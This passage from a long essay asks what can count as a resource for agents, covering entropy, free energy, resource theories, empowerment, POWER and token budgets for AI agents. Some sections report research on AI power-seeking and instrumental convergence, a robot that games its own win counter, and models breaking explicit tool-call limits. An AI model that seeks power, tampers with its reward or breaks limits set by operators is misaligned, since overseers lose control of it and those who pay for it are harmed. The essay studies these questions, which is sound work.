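The probabilities therefore fit the sum and difference of the two quantities just as well as they fit dollars and items. But the choice affects what counts as waste. If we count dollars and items, a department that ends up with fewer items and the same number of dollars has lost something. If we count the sum and the difference, its sum is smaller but its difference is larger, so we can't say it has wasted anything.

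For some quantities, neither a higher nor a lower total is always better. Suppose several people are sitting in a small boat. Each person contributes their weight times their distance from the centre line, with distances to the left counted as positive and distances to the right as negative. These contributions add up, the passengers can change them by moving, and the total affects everyone. But the best total is zero, because the boat tips if the total is too far from zero in either direction.

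Wentworth's original post on the problem gave a different reason to think that more is better, namely that goods like money and energy help with a very wide variety of goals. He called this argument intuitive rather than mathematical. It also starts from goods that we already recognize as resources, whereas the program would have to identify resources without that prior knowledge.

### Control, distance and using things up

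*Distributed Decisions* accepts that some shared information isn't a resource. For example, studying the concrete in the shop's walls could reveal facts that also apply to the factory's walls, but no decision in the company changes those facts. An observer who knows what the decisions are can exclude these facts, but a program given only a physical description would first have to work out which events are decisions. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth said that a resource must be something an agent can control or own, and that he hadn't yet shown how to distinguish an action from an observation.

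In the AXRP interview, he had suggested one way to approach ownership. No physical barrier separates an agent from its surroundings, so he thinks the boundary between them must be an abstraction of the same kind. If that is right, one method might find both the company and its resources. But a boundary isn't enough to establish ownership, since a company can store its goods in someone else's warehouse.

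Wentworth also told the commenter that he wasn't sure how far a summary has to survive. The theorem defines "far away" by a series of nested layers and doesn't measure the distance between them. The summary can also depend on the direction. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that an observer would find different summaries along the two beams. Someone therefore has to choose a direction and a scale to get an answer from the program, much as an observer of the agent with the cookie had to choose the final time.

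The commenter was also puzzled that people use up resources, since a perfectly preserved quantity doesn't get used up. The commenter suggested, as part of an answer, that the money a buyer spends passes to the seller. Similarly, the total in the company's tills can stay the same while individual tills gain and lose money.

This doesn't explain fuel, which is gone once a truck burns it. But the theorem only requires information to survive. If a driver uses ten litres on Monday, the tank will hold ten litres less than it otherwise would have on every later day, until someone fills it to the top. So a quantity can carry information for a long time even while people are using it up.

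The commenter also wondered whether information is the more basic resource, since a person who wants money first needs to know how to earn it. Such knowledge can be brief and spread far, but it doesn't add up like money, because a second copy of the same instructions is worth nothing to someone who already has the first.

### Simulated worlds and natural latents

Wentworth had hoped to have efficient methods for finding summaries in simulated worlds by the middle of 2022. He and Jeffery Andrade both tried to find such summaries in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The Game of Life is very close to the unfamiliar world in Wentworth's original question. He says the attempts "basically did not work", although a related method worked quite well on a neural network that generates images.

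Later work on abstraction has concentrated on natural latents. A latent variable is something we don't observe directly but use to explain what we do observe. It is natural if we can work it out from any one of the observations and if, once we know it, no observation helps us predict the others. Suppose two shops both raise their prices because of the extra 10 cents at station 13. If we know the old prices, we can work out the increase from either shop's new price list, and once we know the increase, seeing one list doesn't help us predict the other.

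*Natural Latents* (2025) shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's term can be translated into the terms of another agent who describes the world differently. The same guarantee lets someone with an old theory choose terms that will still make sense in a new one. These results concern communication and do not show which things agents can spend as resources.

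They also don't carry over easily to resources. Suppose two departments share a budget that varies from year to year, and they always spend all of it. If we know the budget and what one department spent, we can work out what the other spent, so the first condition fails. We can't work out the budget from one department's spending, so the second condition fails too. Both fail because a dollar that one department spends is no longer available to the other, which is also why the money is a resource. The budget would be a natural latent of two memos that both included it, but a program that looked for natural latents in the departments' spending would miss it.

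## Can energy, entropy or freedom of action serve as the resource?

An observer who can't find the resources in a world's causal structure could instead pick something that almost any agent would need. One candidate is energy that can do work, since almost every action uses some. Another is freedom of action, meaning how much an agent could still bring about. Neither depends on a particular agent's tastes, but each would still have to meet Wentworth's two conditions, that more is better and that amounts add up.

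### Ranking states by what can become what

Entropy closely resembles a utility function. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason (1997) derive it from an ordering of equilibrium states, such as still water at 50 °C, without mentioning heat, temperature or molecules. One state is accessible from another if someone can reach it using any equipment they like, provided that the equipment ends up as it began and the only other change is that a weight has moved up or down. Hot water is accessible from cold, because a falling weight can drive a paddle that stirs the water, but the reverse is impossible because the heat would have to go somewhere else.

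Lieb and Yngvason assume that accessibility is transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern assume of preferences. They add a few conditions about dividing and combining systems. They also need the "comparison hypothesis" that, for any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other, which is like completeness for preferences. These assumptions imply that there is a function S, the entropy, such that a state Y of the system is accessible from a state X exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). The entropy of two systems together is the sum of their entropies.

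The definition of S works much like the traveller's utility for Bangkok. We choose two reference states, such as a kilogram of water at 20 °C and a kilogram at 80 °C. The entropy S of a third state X is the largest λ for which we can make X from 1 − λ kilograms of the cold water and λ kilograms of the hot.

Suppose X is a kilogram of water at 50 °C. Mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water produces it, so λ is at least 0.5. Running an engine between 523 grams of hot water and 477 grams of cold until both reach 50 °C also produces X, along with about 5.8 kilojoules of work. No process can make X from a kilogram containing more hot water, so the entropies of water at 20, 50 and 80 °C on this scale are 0, 0.52 and 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for utility, and the amount of hot water corresponds to the traveller's chance of Cardiff.

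In *Utility and entropy* (2001), De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues call the similarity between the two representation problems "astonishing". Both constructions also need at least one strict comparison. Lieb and Yngvason's definition requires a pair of states where the change is possible in only one direction, as *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics* (2014) points out. Without such a pair, every state would have the same entropy, just as every topping has the same utility for a diner who is indifferent between them all.

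The comparison hypothesis is better supported than completeness. Lieb and Yngvason found it hard to see the hypothesis as physically necessary, so they derived it from assumptions about pressure and thermal equilibrium. The nearest equivalent for preferences is Gustafsson's disputed money pump for completeness.

Additivity is also a substantial result, because it holds even when the two systems interact. Lieb and Yngvason remark that if it failed, we would have to rewrite the steam tables whenever someone invented a new steam engine. The result doesn't cover systems of a few atoms, which are too small to have equilibrium states of this kind. Full scaling also fails for stars, since two suns can't combine into a larger sun with the same properties. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) warns that in systems with correlated parts, the usual entropy may have these properties only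 approximately, as the systems become large.

Fewer states can be reached from a state with high entropy, so more entropy is worse for anyone who wants to keep possibilities open. *Smooth entropy in axiomatic thermodynamics* (2018) therefore treats states with lower entropy as more valuable. But "valuable" here refers only to which other states can be reached, regardless of whether anyone wants to reach them.

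### Engines and money pumps

An engine that repeatedly turned heat from a lake into work, returning to its starting state each time, would be a money pump with the lake in the role of the exploited agent. Such an engine is impossible under the Kelvin-Planck version of the second law of thermodynamics, which states that no process can cool a body and do work with no other effect.

The result about prices around a loop shows how close the two ideas are. Suppose the surroundings have a fixed temperature, and let w(i, j) be the most work anyone can get by changing a system from state i to state j, with a negative number if the change costs work. If no cycle of changes yields work, there is a function F such that

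F(i) − F(j) ≥ w(i, j)

for every possible change. This is the earlier inequality with work instead of money, and F is the negative of u. One such function is the free energy, E − TS, where E is the system's energy, S its entropy in physical units and T the temperature of the surroundings. Free energy makes a better resource than energy, because the total amount of energy never changes and so nobody can use it up.

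However, the two arguments draw different conclusions from a cycle. The waiter finds a diner who goes round the loop and concludes that something is wrong with her preferences, while the physicist concludes that no such engine can exist. The diner who pays $3 to get her own slice back and the one who refuses every swap both obey the second law, so the law can't show which of them is coherent. An observer would have to check whether an agent used free energy it could have kept.

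### The price of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer connected free energy with information. A memory that is equally likely to contain 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A memory that someone has reset to 0 has none. Total entropy can't fall, so resetting the memory must release at least this much heat into the surroundings:

kT ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

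at 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C. One joule is therefore enough, in principle, to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and that minimum doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. But the bound doesn't measure the value of having the bit, since the minimum is the same for a random digit as for a digit of the diner's bank balance.

Free energies also add up only if the systems are independent, so that none carries information about another. Suppose two memories are each equally likely to contain 0 or 1, but always contain the same digit. Neither can yield any work by itself. With both, we can flip the second whenever the first contains 1, so that the second always contains 0, and then get up to kT ln 2 of work from it.

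Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, calculates the price of a false belief. Suppose an organism gets work from a source whose states x have probabilities p(x), but acts as if the probabilities were q(x). Compared with an organism that has the right probabilities, it loses

kT × the sum over all x of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

For example, suppose a memory has a 90% chance of containing 0, and both digits have the same energy. An agent that knows this can get an average of 0.37 kT of work from it. An agent that acts as if the chance were 60% gets only 0.14 kT.

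The second agent's probabilities are 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%, so this is not a Dutch book. The agent is coherent but loses work because its probabilities are wrong. Lloyd also shows that if organisms reproduce in proportion to the work they obtain, natural selection shifts the population towards better models of the environment in the same way that Bayes' rule shifts belief towards better hypotheses. Lloyd assumes that work leads to offspring, and the argument doesn't show what any organism wants.

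(Not everything called free energy is an amount of joules. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), for example, uses the term for the expected value of an agent's choices minus a cost for the information needed to make them.)

### Which operations are free?

Physicists also have a general theory of resources. In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) say that many resource theories start by dividing operations into free and costly ones. A resource is then something that nobody can make with the free operations alone.

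Suppose two laboratories can telephone each other but can't exchange quantum particles. A pair of entangled particles, one in each laboratory, is a resource because it lets them transfer a quantum state they couldn't otherwise send. If they could exchange particles freely, they could make as many entangled pairs as they liked. Coecke and colleagues give a similar example from geometry. A drawing of a circle and a square with the same area would be valuable to someone who has only a compass and a straightedge, because those tools can't produce it.

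Free energy depends on the surroundings in the same way. In a room at 20 °C, a kilogram of water at 80 °C can yield up to about 23 kilojoules of work, and a kilogram at 20 °C none. If the surroundings are at 80 °C, the hot water can yield none and the cold water up to about 24 kilojoules. An observer therefore has to know an agent's surroundings to say which kilogram contains more of the resource.

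Even when we know which operations are free, different measures of a resource may disagree. Suppose a ball is in one of four boxes, and an agent can have one of two clues about where it is:

| Clue | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Chance of finding it in one guess | Chance in two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 80% |

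The first clue leaves less uncertainty, as measured by entropy (1.5 bits, compared with about 1.7 for the second). But an agent with two guesses would rather have the second clue. If the only free operation is shuffling the boxes at random, the agent can't turn either clue into the other. Coecke and colleagues therefore regard the ordering of resources by which can be converted into which as more basic than any measure. In a money pump, then, whether an agent gains or loses by trading one clue for the other depends on how many guesses it will have.

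Physical resources aren't always additive either. Coecke and colleagues discuss quantum states that break a symmetry, for instance by picking out a direction in space. By one standard measure, the amount of this resource in N copies grows only as log N, so a hundred copies contain twice as much as ten. They also mention catalysts, which must be present for a change to happen but aren't used up. The diner therefore couldn't pay a waiter by using a catalyst, although the waiter could charge for lending it.

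### Agents that have no use for free energy

Having more free energy can leave an agent no better off, or even worse off. A litre of petrol contains about as much energy as 27 slices of pizza, but a hungry person can't eat it, and she wouldn't want it in her kitchen during a fire. An agent that wanted everything in the universe to be at the same temperature might use free energy along the way, but it would want none left at the end.

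Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, makes free energy a candidate unit of value and defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a physical resource into progress towards its goal. The theory excludes agents that want only a certain amount of something, and it doesn't derive goals from physics. Qian argues that an agent's beliefs can approach a correct answer set by the world, but that its goals have no such answer.

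An agent that does want work needn't value every joule equally. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that how much guaranteed work a rational agent would accept in place of an uncertain source depends on the agent's attitude to risk. The same was true of the woman who valued money logarithmically, so joules are no better than dollars in this respect.

In 2025 an online commenter suggested using thermodynamics differently, as a sign of coherence. An agent that pursues a distant goal optimally must satisfy the Bellman equation at every step. The commenter conjectured that violating this condition would produce physical losses such as backtracking, repeated work and waste heat. Someone agreed in a reply and cited Wentworth and Lorell's theorem as a toy version of the idea.

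Contrary to the conjecture, it seems that an observer could not detect incoherence by measuring how much energy someone uses. A diner could go round the pizza cycle on a touchscreen while using hardly any energy. Someone who sprints for a train uses more energy than if she walked, but wanting to catch the train is not incoherent.

Work in physics supports the second point. In *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle*, Cocconi, Mahault and Piro (2026) model a particle that senses a field and steers by it. They separate the energy used for moving, steering and sensing, and find trade-offs between energy use and how precisely the particle stays in place or follows a path. How much energy the particle should use therefore depends on how much the precision is worth.

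A step that looks wasteful on its own can also be part of a good plan. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) considers an agent that gets work from a series of quantum systems, one at a time. To get the most work overall, the agent has to give up some energy early on to learn what the later systems will be like. It gives up the most when it is most uncertain, unless the series is so unpredictable that learning wouldn't help.

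Still, an agent plausibly wastes free energy if it could have reached the same outcome just as quickly and reliably with less, and has another use for the energy. Wentworth's example of the bacterium that reaches food by a route requiring more energy relies on this claim. But the observer has to know what counts as the same outcome. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), which measures the energy use of AI agents, similarly points out that a system can finish a goal without delivering it, and so look efficient while delivering nothing.

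### Bits of optimization

Wentworth also hoped to measure agents in "bits of optimization", meaning how far they narrow down the possible states of the world. In 2008, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to count these bits. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, find the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and take the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. A diner who gets her favourite of eight desserts has achieved log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Bits from independent choices add up. If she also gets her favourite of four drinks, which is 2 bits, and her taste in one doesn't depend on the other, she has the best of 32 combinations, which is 5 bits.

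But this count requires already knowing her preferences, which we were supposed to infer using the resource. If we ignored preferences and measured only how small a set of states the world ends up in, water freezing in a tray or a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl would also count as optimization. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises a similar objection to defining agency by the ability to return to a stable state, since flames and hurricanes can do this too.

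### Keeping options open

We could count what an agent is still able to do instead of what it has achieved. One measure of this is empowerment, which *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes as the influence an agent can exert over its future sensor states. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can bring about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) combines it with energy in a measure called empowerment per joule. The result depends on which uses of energy we include, and without a suitable convention an agent could get credit for changes that would have happened even if it had waited.

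Empowerment treats all distinguishable states alike, so a choice between a thousand shades of beige counts for more than a choice between life and death. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask how much an agent's options would be worth to agents with many different goals. Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a reward per time step. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If V*(s) is the highest discounted total that an agent can get starting from state s, then

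POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over all goals.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per time step.

For example, suppose a diner has to choose one dessert from a menu and will then get it every day for ever. If it is worth r a day to her, the discounted total from tomorrow onwards is

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ),

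and multiplying by the factor in front leaves r. Her POWER is therefore the average value, over all the tastes she might have, of the best dessert on the menu.

Suppose each dessert's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With one dessert, the average value is 1/2. With two, the chance that both are worth less than x is x², so the average value of the better one is the integral of 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With n desserts, the average value of the best one is n/(n + 1).

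The waiter can now charge for swaps in options. He starts with eight desserts on the menu and crosses out half of the remaining ones each time the diner changes her pizza topping:

| Swaps made | Desserts left | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each swap uses exactly one bit, so the bits add up across swaps. POWER isn't additive in this way, because each swap reduces it by more than the one before, and it stays below 1 however many desserts are on the menu.

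If the last dessert left is lemon tart and the diner only ever wanted lemon tart, she has lost all three bits but nothing she cares about. The last column shows how well someone who doesn't know her tastes would expect her to do. An observer can use it to guess how much worse off a trade will leave her, but not to prove that she has been exploited.

### Menus that don't overlap

An agent that maximizes expected utility is never worse off with a longer menu, provided that the longer menu includes everything on the shorter one and choosing is easy. One reader of Wentworth's post thought that too many options might overwhelm an agent's ability to compute. Comparing menus that share no items is harder. Suppose one café serves only cheesecake, and another serves apple pie and ice cream. With the same random tastes as before, an agent's POWER is 1/2 at the first café and 2/3 at the second.

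If we instead assume that cheesecake is always worth 1 and keep the other values random, the cheesecake café has the highest POWER, at 1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, and that some distributions give the most POWER to a terminal state, which an agent can never leave.

They get around this by comparing each goal with versions of it that swap rewards between states. There are six ways to assign three different values to the three desserts. Cheesecake is best in two of them, and apple pie or ice cream is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of what another choice leads to, most reward functions favour the choice with more options.

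But the count depends on which options we treat as separate. If the cheesecake comes in ten flavours with independent random values, the cheesecake café has a POWER of 10/11. An observer who counts all the flavours as one option will reach the opposite conclusion about which café gives the diner more freedom. Maurice raised this problem when he distinguished two ways of staying at home, and POWER doesn't solve it.

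### Useful for almost any goal?

According to the "instrumental convergence" thesis, some things, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for a very wide range of goals. If so, we would be justified in assuming that an unfamiliar agent wants more of them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis on an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality alone would still bias it towards leaving less to chance and preserving its desires.

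In an online discussion of his work, Gallow was less sure about choices that lead to more choices. More plans begin with them, which favours them, but they also leave more to chance. He had also proved that an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. One critic replied that this is compatible with instrumental convergence. In the café example, each of the three desserts is equally likely to be the best, but two of the three plans begin with a walk to the café that serves apple pie and ice cream.

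*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis but also proves a limit on it. We cannot rank all of an agent's options by power, or by anything else that is useful for most goals, unless we know something about its final goals. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that gives an agent such power is like a café that serves everything the other cafés do.

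In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If the bus costs $2 and the diner has no money, it isn't obvious whether getting $1 promotes her goal of getting home, since she still can't pay the fare.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents won't necessarily pursue whatever would be useful to them. He says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is criticizing arguments that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which need a much stronger premise than a money pump does. For money to be a resource, Thorstad only has to prefer more of it when everything else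 is equal, and he says that he very much hopes to be paid each month. But an observer who counted only dollars would conclude that he was wasting money by not robbing the bank.

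## What could be a resource for an AI agent?

Thorstad can tell us that he likes to be paid, but it is less clear what an AI agent would want more of. Many current agents are language models running in a loop. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its model Claude, describes how the model reads a request, calls tools such as a file editor, receives the results, and repeats this until it has finished.

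Suppose a coding agent prefers version B of a program to version A, C to B, and A to C. It rewrites A as B, B as C, and C as A, and each rewrite takes 1,000 tokens. It has used 3,000 tokens and is back to the version it started with. Whether it has lost anything depends on what we count as a resource.

### The candidates

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it generates, from its external budget, which its actions use up and which may include money, time and stock. The table adds other candidates and applies two of the tests for a resource.

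| Candidate | Do amounts add up across decisions? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money in an account | Yes | The owner, who may let the agent spend some |
| Tokens and computing time | Yes | The agent, up to a limit that the operator sets |
| Steps or tool calls | Yes, but one call may do the work of ten | The agent, up to a limit that the operator sets |
| Space in the context window | Yes at any one moment, but the agent may be able to free space | Partly the agent |
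| Training reward | Yes, within one attempt at a task | The training process |
| Permissions | No | The developer or operator |

We also have to ask whether having more of each is better for the agent. Suppose a company gives an agent $500 for a plane ticket and the agent finds one for $300. The other $200 goes back to the company, so saving it benefits the agent only if the agent cares about the company's money. Instructions may give it a reason to care. In Lin and colleagues' simulated warehouse, the agent's task is to make as much cash as possible, so more money is better for the agent if it is pursuing that task.

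Allowing an AI agent more tool calls can make it perform worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a calculator for a set of difficult maths problems. When they let it use the calculator on at most 20% of the problems, it scored 14%. When they raised the limit to 80%, it scored 4%, because it often used the calculator badly. An agent that knew when not to use the calculator would lose nothing by having more calls available. But the models they tested often broke explicit limits on calls, and information about costs sometimes made their decisions worse.

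The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. It is more like warehouse space, which Lin and colleagues measure in item-weeks, than like money, because both how much the agent stores and how long it stores it matter. If an agent reads a 10,000-token log file and keeps it in the window for 20 steps, it has used 200,000 token-steps. More space is useful to an agent with a lot to remember, but an agent with a short task may never fill the window.

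Permissions resemble the recipes that the diner couldn't use as payment. An agent with permission to read a folder can read it many times without using up the permission, and having the same permission twice is no better than having it once. An operator can make an agent worse off by withdrawing a permission, but there is no common unit for adding the right to read a folder to the right to send email.

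### When unspent tokens are worthless

Tokens may seem the best candidate because developers already budget them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets an operator tell Claude how many tokens it has for a whole task, including thinking, tool calls and tool results. Claude sees a countdown as it works. The budget is advisory and is meant to help Claude prioritize its work and finish it tidily.

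But suppose the coding agent cares only about finishing its task, and its unspent tokens disappear when it does. The task will need somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens, with every number in that range equally likely. If the agent has a strict limit of 100,000 tokens, it is certain to finish even if it goes round the circle first, so the circle costs it nothing. If the limit is 50,000, its chance of finishing is

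(50,000 − 20,000) / 40,000 = 75%.

Going round the circle first leaves it 47,000 tokens, which lowers the chance to 67.5%. In general, if F(b) is the chance of finishing with b tokens, a circle that takes k tokens lowers the agent's chance by

F(b) − F(b − k).

If an agent's token limit is high enough, an extra token doesn't help it, so tokens have a shadow price of zero. An observer who counts tokens will then record a loss even though the agent is no worse off. The operator could let the agent carry unspent tokens over to its next task, but this gives them value only if the agent expects to have a next task and cares about it.

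An agent that uses few tokens doesn't necessarily want to save them. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude may not use its whole budget for reasoning, especially when the budget is above 32,000 tokens. It may have nothing more to work out. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows an agent how many calls to each tool it has used and has left, along with the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." If the agent then makes fewer calls, it may just be following that instruction.

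Agents can also waste tokens by mistake. Lin and colleagues showed five models their own partly finished attempts at tasks and asked whether they could still succeed. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model predicted failure would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed attempts and lowered the success rate by at most 4.2 percentage points. So when an agent spends its last tokens on a hopeless task, an observer can't tell whether it doesn't care about tokens or wrongly expects to succeed.

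### Why reward isn't something the agent spends

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and training changes the model so that it more often does what scored well. The score is called the reward. The agent can't spend it like money, because it has no balance of reward to draw on. It can't trade half a point for a better version of a program, or use the points from one attempt in the next. Once training is over, there may be no reward at all.

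Reward matters in a different way, because it determines which resources the agent is trained to conserve. Suppose the coding agent gets 1 point if its program passes a set of tests, minus c points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. Going round the circle then loses the agent 3c points. If c is 0.01, an agent that skips the circle scores 0.03 points more, so training will tend to remove the circle. If c is 0 and the token limit is generous, both agents get the same score, so the reward doesn't favour either.

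Even if training removes the circle, the agent may have learned to be brief without caring how many tokens it has. An agent could also come to want the score itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot with a counter for the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize the number on the counter, it can change the number without playing chess. But the number is then what the robot wants, not a resource it gives up to get something else.

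### Whose loss is it?

Someone has to pay for the 3,000 tokens, even if the coding agent has no preference for using fewer. In *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Avilla (2026) warns that an unattended agent may keep retrying an unreliable test until morning, and that without a spending cap the customer will "find out from the invoice". The cap Avilla describes covers every thread of work in a session, and the platform pauses the session when spending reaches that limit.

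The company that gets the invoice has lost money, but it is not obvious that the agent has. If the agent is one running instance of the model, the circle uses up its token budget and some of its context window. If the agent is the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and shared by all instances, the circle does not change them unless someone later trains the model on the attempt.

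A group of instances is harder to judge. Suppose two instances share a budget of 100,000 tokens, and one gives the other 5,000 in return for help. The group has lost nothing, like the couple who keep their money in one account. Now suppose each instance has its own budget of 50,000. The first finishes its task with 20,000 tokens left, and the second runs out when it needs only 2,000 more. Perhaps neither wasted any tokens, and no trader took any. But the company has paid for 80,000 tokens and has one unfinished task, although moving 2,000 tokens from the first instance to the second would have let both finish.

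Biologists and philosophers have a similar debate about whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes four questions that people in this debate often confuse. For AI, it helps to distinguish training, which changes the weights, from customers' choices between whole products. An agent that goes in a circle may lose customers who pay by the token, even if the circle doesn't reduce its reward.

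### Why energy counts for a bacterium

Wentworth's example of a system with an obvious resource was the bacterium *E. coli*. Natural selection works against bacteria that waste energy, so we have a reason to count energy as a resource even without observing what the bacterium chooses. The microbiology website Biology as Poetry explains that an organism can't use the same unit of energy for both survival and reproduction, so even copying a gene or making a protein may be a burden.

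But selection favours bacteria that leave more descendants, which aren't always the ones that use energy most efficiently. Frank (2022), in a book on microbes, describes how some grow quickly but use resources inefficiently, while others grow slowly but get more offspring from the same resources. Suppose a fast microbe divides every hour and gets 10 cells from a unit of food, while a slow one divides every two hours and gets 20. If food is plentiful, one fast cell becomes 64 cells in six hours and one slow cell becomes 8. If each has only one unit of food, the fast microbe ends up with 10 cells and the slow one with 20. An observer who counts only food will call the fast microbe wasteful in both cases, but when food is plentiful, it is using the extra food to save time.

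Even if we know that energy matters, we still have to decide which goals and beliefs to attribute to *E. coli*. Its goal could be reaching food, surviving the day or leaving descendants. Its model of the world might include how much sugar is nearby, or only whether the amount is rising. Some choices would make the claim that it maximizes expected utility as trivial as the same claim about a rock.

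An AI agent's resources are in some ways easier to analyze than a bacterium's, because people write down the agent's task and can count its tokens. But an AI agent's survival depends less closely on its energy use. A company may run more copies of a model that uses twice as much electricity as another if customers prefer its answers.

### Will pressure against waste make AI coherent?

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro defined a system as exploited if it loses resources without any compensating benefit by its own values. Cyclic preferences, for example, would make a system waste time and energy. Competitors in markets and in nature put pressure only on weaknesses they are already exploiting, but Omohundro expected an AI that can improve itself to look for every possible weakness and remove it, if this didn't take too many resources.

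Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on Omohundro's website, predicts that rational agents will try not to waste a single joule, atom or bit of storage. They will divide each resource among their parts much as Robert divided his hospital budget. This may be a good description of a system that already maximizes expected utility, but it doesn't explain why a system would start doing so.

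Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a version of the pizza cycle in which a traveller pays $50 for each of three taxi rides and ends up where she started. The article assumes that her preference for money, or for something money can buy, is coherent, so the trip leaves her worse off. An AI that did this might notice the waste and change its behaviour, its programmers might object to paying for the rides, or reinforcement learning might remove the habit.

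These three pressures may act on different resources. The coding agent itself has a reason to stop cycling only if it has another use for the tokens. Its programmers have a reason to stop it if they pay for the tokens, and reinforcement learning will remove the cycle only if the cycle lowers the reward. Arbital accepts that an inconsistency that doesn't harm the agent may survive.

AI Impacts gives four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, respond to the possible loss by becoming coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The third condition can fail even in an agent that reasons carefully. If the agent thinks each of three trades is good, it might conclude that losing money is good, because the three trades together lose money.

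An agent's creators could also make the changes. But they may want it to share their preferences, in which case it will become only as coherent as they are. AI Impacts concludes that there is a "coherence force" of unknown strength, which may often be too weak to matter.

If an agent reforms, Grace expects it to end up wanting much the same things as before. For example, if it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some exact sequence of trades. This seems plausible, and it would make the trivial utility functions over whole histories unlikely in practice. But it assumes the agent already wants something like balls or money.

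### Bales's reply

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that even very capable AI systems probably won't avoid exploitation completely. He points out that companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans in these orders:

- X, Y, Z
- Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y

If two of a board's three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, majority voting gives the board cyclic preferences. Boards presumably still vote because such cycles do them little harm, or because voting has other advantages. If the pressure on a company acts on its profits, a cycle that doesn't reduce them can survive.

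Bales thinks the benefits of being immune to money pumps are smaller than they seem. Someone could exploit an AI with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral only if they knew about those preferences, wanted to exploit them and had some of the mineral. An AI with perfectly coherent preferences would still be vulnerable to lies, threats and traders who know more than it does.

Immunity also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching the AI about finance, and making fully consistent choices takes too much computation if the AI has a detailed picture of the world. An AI that helps to train its successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the coding agent's successor ranks C first, B second and A third. The successor will spend tokens turning A into C, but the coding agent prefers A to C, so it would consider this worse than wasting the tokens.

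Bales notes that there is also no money pump for continuity, because paying a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster isn't a guaranteed loss.

Bales suggests a weaker claim, that AI systems will be pushed towards coherence, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is more plausible than the claim that they will all become coherent. But most of his argument about benefits concerns hostile traders, and the coding agent can waste tokens without meeting one. Bales acknowledges this kind of loss in a footnote, though he thinks it justifies only limited immunity. If the agent goes round its circle a million times a day, it uses three billion tokens, and whoever pays for them has a strong reason to remove that particular circle.

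Bales suggests narrowing down the utility functions that a coherent AI might have by studying current training methods, or by arguing that capable systems will have fairly simple ones. Either approach could help us name a resource, but we would still need evidence about the particular system.

### Exploitable by whom?

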